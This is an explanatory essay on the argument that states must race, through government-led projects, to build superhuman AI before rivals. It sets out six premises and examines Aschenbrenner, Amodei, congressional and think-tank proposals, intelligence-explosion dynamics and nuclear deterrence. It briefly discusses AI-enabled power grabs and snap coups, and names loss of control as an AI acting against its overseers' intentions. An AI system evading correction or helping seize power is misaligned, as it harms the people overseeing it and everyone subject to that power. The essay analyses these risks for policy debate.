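# Fear of rival power grabs as a justification for national AGI projects

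## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

The racing argument is that a state must reach superhuman AI before its rivals do, through a project its own government leads. Supporters fear that a rival that got there first could use the lead to dominate everyone else.

Any state could reason this way about any rival, but in most versions the state is the United States and the rival is usually China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Katzke and Futerman quote an official example in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who make the comparison have in mind a single invention that shifts the balance of power at once, and an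 enemy who may already be working on it.

### What the race is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary slightly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A year later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) required this only for most cognitive tasks.

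Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as AI more capable than large organisations of people. That comparison is probably more useful for a question about states, because armies and intelligence services are large organisations.

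"Superhuman AI" covers both superintelligence and AGI that exceeds human experts, because in many cases the difference does not matter. It matters, though, in defining the race. Katzke and Futerman describe a race to superintelligence because that is the clearest case for a decisive military lead. They note that with AGI, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by building it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid choosing between the two by defining the end of the race as whatever level of AI is powerful enough to let its owner dominate others.

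### How a small lead could become a large one

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). If this step repeats, each machine builds a better successor.

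In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an intelligence explosion in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. In the loop they describe, AI systems become good enough at AI research to enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it further. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved program to work almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

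The loop may not speed up, because although each round adds researchers, discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues express this balance as a number, r, the "returns to research effort". When r is above 1, the workforce grows enough to outweigh the added difficulty, and progress accelerates. When r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and when it is below 1, progress slows.

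Acceleration matters to the racing argument because it can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two states follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader always has about 1.4 times the follower's capability. Now suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. After eighteen months the leader is twice as capable as the follower, and four and a half months later it is nearly five times as capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, state the general rule that when growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone is on the same trajectory.

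### Dominance and power grabs

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Some authors, including Katzke and Futerman, say "decisive military advantage" instead. Katzke and Futerman write that, to provide one, AI would have to raise military capability so abruptly that other states could neither build their own in time nor interfere. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation is hard to coerce.

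A project could also gain dominance without open force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions about a US project of this kind, including whether propaganda and persuasion could secure the advantage without an attack. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility in its note *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government "organically" if the intelligence explosion is large enough.

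A power grab is the use of an advantage to seize power beyond lawful or accepted limits. An actor can hold an advantage without using it this way. One state can seize power over others, which is the danger that motivates the racing argument. A person or group could also use the same AI to seize power inside a state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) covers both dangers. Under what it calls the "dominance doctrine", the first actor to build superintelligence could forcibly stop all other AI programmes and make its position permanent. It also warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system overturns the political or military authority above them.

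Either kind of power grab would produce power concentration, in which very few people control a society or the world. Power can also concentrate lawfully, as when a legislature grants a leader emergency powers and never revokes them. Loss of control is a separate danger, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. No state, including the one that built the system, would then have won the race.

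### What counts as a national AGI project

A national AGI project is a government-directed programme to build superhuman AI. The government may own the laboratories or lead private ones.

In the loosest arrangement, private companies do the work under government contracts and share security with the state, for instance through cleared staff and protected data centres. In a closer arrangement, the government also holds shares. President Trump said in June 2026 that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie...*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a stake of five percent in the leading companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...* (Moon, 2026). In a directed consortium, which is closer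 still, companies stay private but pool their researchers and computing power under a government plan. The tightest arrangement is a nationalised laboratory, which the state owns and runs.

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, sorts these arrangements by ownership into "hard" nationalisation (the state owns the company outright) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes and partnerships). The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sorts them by authority and expects Washington to escalate in stages. The government would first gain visibility through reporting and evaluations, then attach conditions to training runs and releases. It would next set up classified development streams and take priority over hardware and power. It would take over the labs outright only if these measures fell short or a crisis struck.

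Authority is a better guide than ownership to whether a company belongs to a national AGI project, because owning shares need not give a government control, and a contract can give it a good deal. A company belongs to such a project if officials decide what it builds and who may use the result, regardless of who owns the stock, but not if it merely sells to the government. The same test applies to China, for which the Cairo Review prefers the phrase "state steering". The Chinese government can shape what private laboratories do through party channels, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize them.

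The racing argument does not settle whether a government should choose a single centralised project or several that each work closely with the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares these two options.

### The six premises

Written out in full, the racing argument needs six premises.

1. The first state to reach superhuman AI could dominate the rest.
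2. A rival will get there first unless one's own state outruns it, and would use the lead to dominate.
3. Getting there first securely takes a government-led project.
4. That power would be much less dangerous in the hands of one's own state.
5. Racing does not itself make the feared outcome more likely.
6. Nothing else guards against the rival as well.

Premise 1 concerns what the technology can do, and premise 2 concerns the rival's progress and intentions, so a person can accept one and doubt the other. On premise 2, Katzke and Futerman add that the argument assumes states are reasonably rational and know what superhuman AI would mean for them, because a government that did not know would have no reason to race. In premise 3, "securely" matters as much as "first", because a rival that can steal the finished system has not really lost the race.

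Premise 4 is comparative, so a supporter can admit that superhuman AI would be dangerous in American hands and still hold that it would be far more dangerous in Chinese ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish an argument from national self-interest, which requires only that the state itself be better off for winning, from a moral argument, which requires that the world be better off. The moral version assumes more, because the winner must also treat outsiders tolerably. Premise 4 also assumes that the state that develops AGI can control it, as it controls other technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre calls this the unstated assumption behind racing.

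Premise 5 would be false if a government's own project led the rival to speed up, a dynamic that international relations scholars call a security dilemma. It would also be false if the project led the rival to launch a preventive attack, meaning an attack or act of sabotage to stop an opponent from gaining a future advantage. Premise 6 compares racing with every other response to the same fear, from negotiated limits to deterrence.

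Supporters usually state the first four premises and assume the last two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set out to describe the view fairly before attacking it, find four usual assumptions behind racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that an actor who controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who obtains this advantage, and that some other actor is racing or likely to. Every version of the argument needs the first assumption, and the other three correspond to premises 1, 2 and 4. Advocates of a national project add premise 3. Premises 5 and 6 are not on the list.

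Both enter the argument through the way supporters picture the choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone scores 4, and the other scores 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing is therefore the better move whether the rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0).

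The reasoning is valid for the game as defined. But the game assumes premise 5, because each player takes the other's move as given, so neither state can make the other more likely to race, and no outcome includes an attack before the race ends. It also assumes premise 6, because each player can only race or do nothing. Katzke and Futerman instead model the game as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome but will race if it expects the other to.

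### Three claims that resemble it

Politicians and executives often use the word "race" for positions that need much less than these six premises.

One is that a country should keep a general technological lead. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged this to be the dominant view in US politics and argued that it need not include a race to superintelligence. The benefits of a general lead come by degrees, and a country that falls behind can catch up. The case for such a lead can still be worded as a race to superintelligence. A US government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" that it intends to win, but the prize it describes is to "set the global standards" and collect economic and security rewards, and its initiatives include a competition for schoolchildren. A case of this kind uses mild forms of premises 2 and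 4, namely that a rival may pull ahead and that it is better if one's own country leads. It does not need premise 1, so someone who thinks that no lead in AI could ever be decisive can consistently hold it.

Another claim is that a rival should be slowed, for example by denying it advanced chips. People often conflate this with the case for racing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that anyone who accepts the case for racing has a reason to hold competitors back. But someone can accept the case for slowing a rival without accepting the case for racing. The case for slowing a rival depends on premise 2, and also on premise 1 if the fear is domination and not just a stronger military. It doesn't need premise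 3 or premise 4, because it leaves open who should build superhuman AI, so a person who wants nobody to build it can still support chip controls. Slowing the rival is also an alternative to racing, and if it worked well enough on its own, premise 6 would be false.

The third claim is that governments should leave AI companies unregulated because China is not regulating its own. Like the racing argument, it assumes that a rival is close behind and that delay is harmful, which is the first half of premise 2. If the fear is that the rival would use its lead to dominate, the claim also relies on premise 1 and the rest of premise 2. If the fear is of losing business, the claim is about the general lead. It also assumes that China does not regulate AI and that regulation slows companies down appreciably, neither of which is among the six premises.

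Racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, gives a state a reason not to bind its own developers with rules that might slow them, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" as part of the race narrative. But the case for leaving companies alone is hard to reconcile with premise 3, because a government that directs a national AGI project tells companies what to build and decides who may have it, which is more intrusive than most regulation. The R Street Institute recognizes this conflict and rejects government ownership and control of AI no matter who proposes it, naming national security hawks among those who do.

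## The case as its supporters make it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote probably the fullest version of the racing argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published online in June 2024. Unlike most supporters, he addresses all six premises, some much more fully than others.

### Aschenbrenner on military power

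Premise 1 is that the first state to reach superhuman AI could dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner believes this because he expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but he puts the American-led coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects, each year of lead would amount to at least ten years of technology, so a state two or three years ahead would have an advantage like the coalition's. He thinks one year might be enough.

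Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a nuclear arsenal before anyone could use it. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the warheads, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He adds that if the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

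He admits that unknown frictions could slow all this down. The Gulf War comparison doesn't help in judging them, because it shows what better weapons do once an army has them, but not how quickly a country can turn designs into weapons in the field.

### Aschenbrenner on China

In 2024, Aschenbrenner judged China's best models comparable to those of second-tier American labs, and he did not claim that China was racing. "If and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", he argued, the Chinese Communist Party would make an extraordinary effort, and it could catch up if it managed to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

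He argued that China could plausibly build more because the largest training clusters would need roughly 100 gigawatts of electricity, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. China's chips were worse, but he did not think this would stop it. Huawei's Ascend 910B gave perhaps a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, and chips are only part of the cost of a data centre.

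The theft matters more to his case. He credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and expected them to give American labs an advantage equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought the labs' security was so weak that Chinese spies could take the key ideas. They might also take the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With a stolen copy of an AI that can do AI research, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and it could overtake the United States if it was less cautious.

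At this point the chapter also introduces premise 3, that getting there first securely takes a government-led project. Aschenbrenner wants the labs locked down, the big clusters built in the United States, and AI companies working with the military and intelligence services. He doesn't forecast an actual government project until the next chapter.

He expects the Chinese leadership to take AGI seriously once it sees progress, mostly American: leaps in capability, companies worth ten trillion dollars and trillion-dollar clusters. The American build-out would then help to bring about the Chinese effort that is supposed to justify it, which counts against premise 5, that racing does not itself make the feared outcome more likely. He could reply that companies will build the clusters for profit whatever Washington decides, but a declared national project might still cause more alarm than commercial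 growth alone.

### Aschenbrenner on who should win

Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would remove that weakness, because a ruler could have robotic forces "programmed to be perfectly obedient" and AI systems that check every citizen for dissent. Such a dictatorship might never end, and it could impose its will on other countries.

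He says he prefers a democratic winner because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can notice its mistakes and change, not because he believes "our values are better". He then lists the Chinese government's record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the aim of taking Taiwan. Yet he concedes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and allows that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. His argument for premise 4 is therefore that even a moderate chance of a winner locking in a permanent tyranny is too great a risk.

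The same reasoning applies to the United States. Aschenbrenner writes that it will be hard "for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use this power, and he hopes that the country can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of its constitution. But a perfectly obedient army would remove the same check on an American president as on a Chinese one.

### Spending the lead on safety

Critics often object that racing makes loss of control more likely because competitors cut corners. Aschenbrenner accepts this danger but attributes it to close races. He argues that a state with a large enough lead can be careful, and can "cash in" part of that lead by moving computing power and time from capabilities to safety research.

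Aschenbrenner argues that a larger American lead would make the race safer because it would leave time to pause. He imagines that, partway through an intelligence explosion, researchers might need a six-month delay to be sure they can control what they are building. A country with a two-year lead could take the six months and still be eighteen months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, and he thinks the United States would almost certainly not pause if its lead were that small.

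The argument is serious, and it turns a consideration that critics raise against racing into a reason to race. But it requires the leader to know roughly how far ahead it is, which is hard when the rival works in secret. It also requires the leader to give up some of its advantage voluntarily. This is in tension with premise 1, because the more decisive a few months of lead would be, the more frightening it is to give them up.

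Aschenbrenner defends premise 6, that nothing else guards against the rival as well, by using the same point about months to dismiss treaties. He writes that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated and built more still could not escape retaliation. A state that cheated on an AI treaty, however, might gain a decisive advantage in a few months. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", at least in the early phase, and would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

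The timing is meant to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the American effort. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this risk, writing that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous" at the start. But a rival has the most reason to attack when it can see that it has lost, so the plan depends on the rival believing the promise.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related plan in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Under this "entente", a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its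 strategy (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

Amodei's bargain differs from Aschenbrenner's in its timing. Aschenbrenner would negotiate with China after the outcome was clear, while Amodei would start by offering benefits to third countries and use their support to build pressure. Their goals are much the same. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* says Amodei's essay envisages, among other things, "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies".

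Amodei's plan relies on premises 1, 2 and 4. Its version of premise 1 is milder, because the coalition could succeed by attracting countries as well as by overpowering them. The plan does not depend on premise 3, because private companies could keep building the AI while governments controlled exports and formed alliances.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the plan is against the United States' own national security interests. He also reported that some people in these circles privately use blunter names for it, such as "crush China". A writer in the magazine Current Affairs objected to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and pointed out that the American military, which would wield much of this power, answered to a president who had just invaded another country. The writer's objection is to premise 4, and forming a coalition resolves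 it only if the other members can restrain the strongest one.

Amodei had moved some way towards this worry by January 2026, when he published a long essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". He still held that democracies must outpace autocracies, and Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists export controls on chips for China among his remedies. But he also called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the essay's central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This adds a condition to premise 4, which is that power is safer with democracies only while they remain democratic.

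Anthropic made the competitive half of the case at greater length in May 2026. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, the company wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", and that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power. It cites an estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at four percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two percent in 2027. Chinese labs nevertheless remained close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributed partly to smuggled chips and to the use of American computing power through data centres abroad. Anthropic concluded that the United States should stop making it easier for China to catch up, but did not call for any government to build AI itself.

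In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, this time urging AI companies to increase the power of their models more slowly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that he agreed and would match the commitment. A slowdown by the leading American companies is close to what Aschenbrenner meant by cashing in a lead, except that the companies were offering to use their lead this way though no government had asked them to.

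### Calls for a government programme

Neither of Amodei's proposals for outpacing autocracies requires a national AGI project. The best-known call for one came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated 19 November, was that Congress should create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission used a demanding definition of AGI, under which systems must match or exceed human capabilities in all cognitive domains and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

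Two specific recommendations followed. Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It should also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. Both measures would speed up private companies' work, but neither would by itself let officials decide what those companies build or who may use it. The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a much larger role for the state than these steps would create.

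The commission gives no argument alongside its recommendation, so its reasons have to be drawn from elsewhere. In the report's introduction, it says China's leadership uses technology to modernise its military quickly and suppress dissent, and wants to displace the United States as the leading global power. These claims support premise 4 and the part of premise 2 about China's intentions. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's view that the two countries are "neck and neck", and that which one leads depends on the technology. That view concerns emerging technologies in general and does not establish that China was close to AGI or trying to build it.

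Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued from history, telling Reuters that countries that are "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power (quoted in the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*). This is a weaker claim than premise 1. Britain shifted the balance of power by industrialising first, but it never gained the ability to impose its will on every other great power. A shift like that could justify heavy investment in AI, but it would not make second place intolerable.

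The commission's priorities seem to have changed. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, its top recommendation in November 2025 was a new federal body to consolidate economic statecraft. The 2025 report still used some of the language of a race. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes a passage saying that "Whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will control, among other things, the encryption of the digital economy. But the passage supported an initiative that was mainly about quantum technology.

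The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to models. The summary of its 30 recommendations in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) includes no AGI programme. The AI proposals it describes are defensive, such as independent security assessments for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips to China show that the sales won't take capacity the United States needs. A change of leadership probably doesn't explain the shift, because Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, the commissioners who discussed the AGI recommendation with Axios for *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), were chair and vice chair when the 2026 report appeared.

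In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, went further towards a state project. In *Memos to the President* it proposed several parallel "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. It argued that the country could sustain more than one because AGI depends on more than hardware. One would be a large AGI cluster on a military base near Washington, where military engineers and quick permits would speed up construction. The president's "AI Czar" would oversee it and a general would lead it, much as a general helped to run Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. A steering committee reporting to the president would start the work within six months, and an infrastructure bank would provide long-term loans and investment.

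The Special Competitive Studies Project also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn into weapons against the United States. The Project did not settle how far the government should take over private labs, and listed "The Nationalization Issue" among the matters to clarify.

The think tank supported premise 3 by arguing that China was better organised. The United States had stronger companies and almost nine times China's private AI investment in 2023. But it had no named national AGI programme, while China had at least two state-backed institutes openly pursuing AGI. China also generated about twice as much electricity in 2022. These facts make a reasonable case for more public investment, but a weaker case for having the government run the work, since the American lead the think tank describes came from private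 firms.

The organisation's version of premise 1 is also surprisingly modest. It mostly describes an economic competition, presenting AGI as the next "general purpose technology" after electricity and computers and promising the winner "dominance for the next century". Its plan for a state project is more detailed than Aschenbrenner's, although he has a more extreme view of what superhuman AI could do.

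### The official language of winning

American officials have adopted the goal of winning the AI race much more readily than the idea of a state project. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It relies mainly on lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and exports of American AI to allies. The strategy is for private companies to build a general lead, and the plan's central claim does not depend on the race ending at a single moment.

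President Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 sound closer to the full racing argument. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, ChinaTechNews, 2026) and argued that China would be the main winner if AI slowed down. In the slogan, he asserts premise 1 without describing how winning would lead to dominance, and the slogan would fit a commercial contest as well as a military one.

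Trump's position on safety is very different from Aschenbrenner's. Basu reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that the president called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and argued that any slowdown would waste the American lead over China. Aschenbrenner valued the lead partly because the country could use some of it to work on safety. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to do that. This is a weakness in the "healthy lead" argument, which depends on the people in charge at the critical moment sharing Aschenbrenner's view of the risk.

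Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Supporters of premise 4 usually argue that elections, courts and a constitution make American power safer than Chinese power, whereas Trump's version relies on the president's character.

None of these statements is a call for a national AGI project. On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" and said he would soon appoint an AI czar, but according to Lau and colleagues, he promised in the same post that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ten days later he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord in which the companies committed to internal controls and independent auditors. Between the announcement and the accord, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on its own initiative. If the government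 had directed the work, it would have made that decision itself, and Trump's stated view of slowdowns suggests it would have decided differently.

### The argument seen from Beijing

Full Chinese versions of the racing argument, with the United States as the rival that must not get there first, are hard to find in public. Chinese officials do complain of American dominance in AI, but they usually draw a different conclusion from it. Premier Li Qiang warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a new organisation for international cooperation. His warning is close to premise 1, but he used it to argue for shared access, which would also suit a country that is behind. Public statements are weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes in private, because it controls its press.

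A Chinese strategist could build most of the same argument from American texts. Aschenbrenner describes how the leader in superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces, and he wants the United States to be that leader. The Special Competitive Studies Project asks for options to destroy rival AGI systems, and the White House names global dominance as its aim. If the country names were swapped, these passages would supply premise 1 and much of premise 2. Premise 4 would need more adaptation, but a Chinese reader could prefer the Communist Party to foreign domination without thinking the Party benign. To reassure that reader, the United States would have to make its promise of noninterference credible just after acquiring the means to break it.

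## Would the first state to reach superhuman AI be able to dominate?

Washington and Beijing could each make the racing argument against the other, but both would need premise 1, that the first state to reach superhuman AI could dominate the rest. Supporters argue for this premise in three steps, and the argument could fail at any of them. In their account, AI takes over AI research, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability, and the leader uses that capability to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons.

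### From a lead in time to a lead in weapons

The process starts with an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be seeing its early stages, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering behind new AI systems. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests the explosion could go far, because chip production and algorithms both have many orders of magnitude of growth left.

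IAPS also describes how a leader might interfere with its rivals' AI work while building up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage, perhaps with entirely new weapons. Because the military advantage comes last, a leader that sabotaged a rival's data centres early on would be attacking a state that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Nobody can say exactly what the new weapons would be. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists the usual proposals, which include the kind of sensors that Aschenbrenner describes, a cyberattack that completely disarms the enemy, and AI that outthinks and outfights human soldiers. A state could also come to dominate more slowly, through economic growth. If its economy grew many times faster than its rivals', it could build far more weapons than they could, or make other countries depend on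 its goods and technology.

### A six-month lead, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that two states make AI progress at the same pace, with one of them six months ahead. The leader automates AI research and from then on progresses ten times as fast. In the next six months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The rival has only just automated its own research by then, so the gap has grown from six months to five years. For a sense of scale, five years before December 2026, ChatGPT was still about a year from release.

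With a speed-up of two, the leader makes only 12 months of progress in the same half-year and ends up one year ahead, which is a much weaker basis for domination.

The evidence for how large a speed-up is realistic is mostly forecasts. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. A factor of ten is therefore a reasonable guess, but the experts were judging technology in general, and they allowed five years for the acceleration, while the example assumes it happens at once.

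Now suppose the rival copies the leader's models at the end of month five. By then the leader has made 50 months of progress since automating its research, and the rival, still a month short of automating its own, is 51 months behind. The theft closes the gap completely, and the gap stays closed if the rival has enough chips to progress as fast as the leader. If it has fewer chips and manages only half the leader's speed, it is five months behind at the end of month six, instead of the 60 it would have been without the theft.

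The lead never grows in calendar time. Once the rival has automated its own research and matches the leader's speed, it reaches each level of capability six months after the leader did, with or without an intelligence explosion. To dominate, the leader would have to do something decisive within those six months or use them to hold the rival back.

### What a decisive advantage requires

Katzke and Futerman say a decisive military advantage would require both an abrupt leap in military capability and the undermining of nuclear deterrence. They assume both for the sake of argument, because they want to show how dangerous a race would be if its supporters were right about the technology.

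A gradual improvement could be decisive only if one state developed superintelligence unimpeded, which Katzke and Futerman think unlikely. The racing argument therefore depends on superintelligence resembling the atomic bomb more than the Industrial Revolution. In the example, a tenfold speed-up looks like a leap, but a twofold one does not.

Nuclear deterrence is very hard to undermine. As Katzke and Futerman point out, the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing even one major city. Even a leading state that could destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons might not dare to attack.

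An attacker trying to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would need a near-perfect chance of destroying each one. Suppose the rival keeps 200 weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all 200 is about 82 percent, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance that at least one survives.

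This calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A flaw in something all the weapons share, such as the network that carries launch orders, could disable many of them at once. Cyberattacks are therefore probably more worrying than better missiles.

### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would not meet this standard. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published by the research organisation RAND.

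Fearon objects to debates in which people can credit AI with any ability they like. He calls this "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, no defence would be worth discussing. Racing would make no sense either, because no safeguards could make it safe to trust even one's own government with such powers.

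He therefore starts with what a superintelligence could not do. If a general chooses between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. An AI also could not reliably predict how a war would unfold, because it would lack most of the information it needed and small events can have large effects.

These limits matter for a surprise attack on a nuclear arsenal. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. An AI might estimate the chance of success at 99 percent, but its owners would have no good way to tell whether the estimate was accurate. Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who makes the stronger claim that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough,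 because the problem is computationally intractable.

A cyberattack on the defender's command systems would avoid some of these difficulties, but Fearon expects its effects to be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. The defender could also disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly and protect radio messages by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes.

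Missile defence has a different weakness, since a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. Fearon suggests that a state facing a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, China could move its missile submarines to Qinghai Lake and Russia could use Lake Baikal. A state would not need advanced AI of its own for most of these measures.

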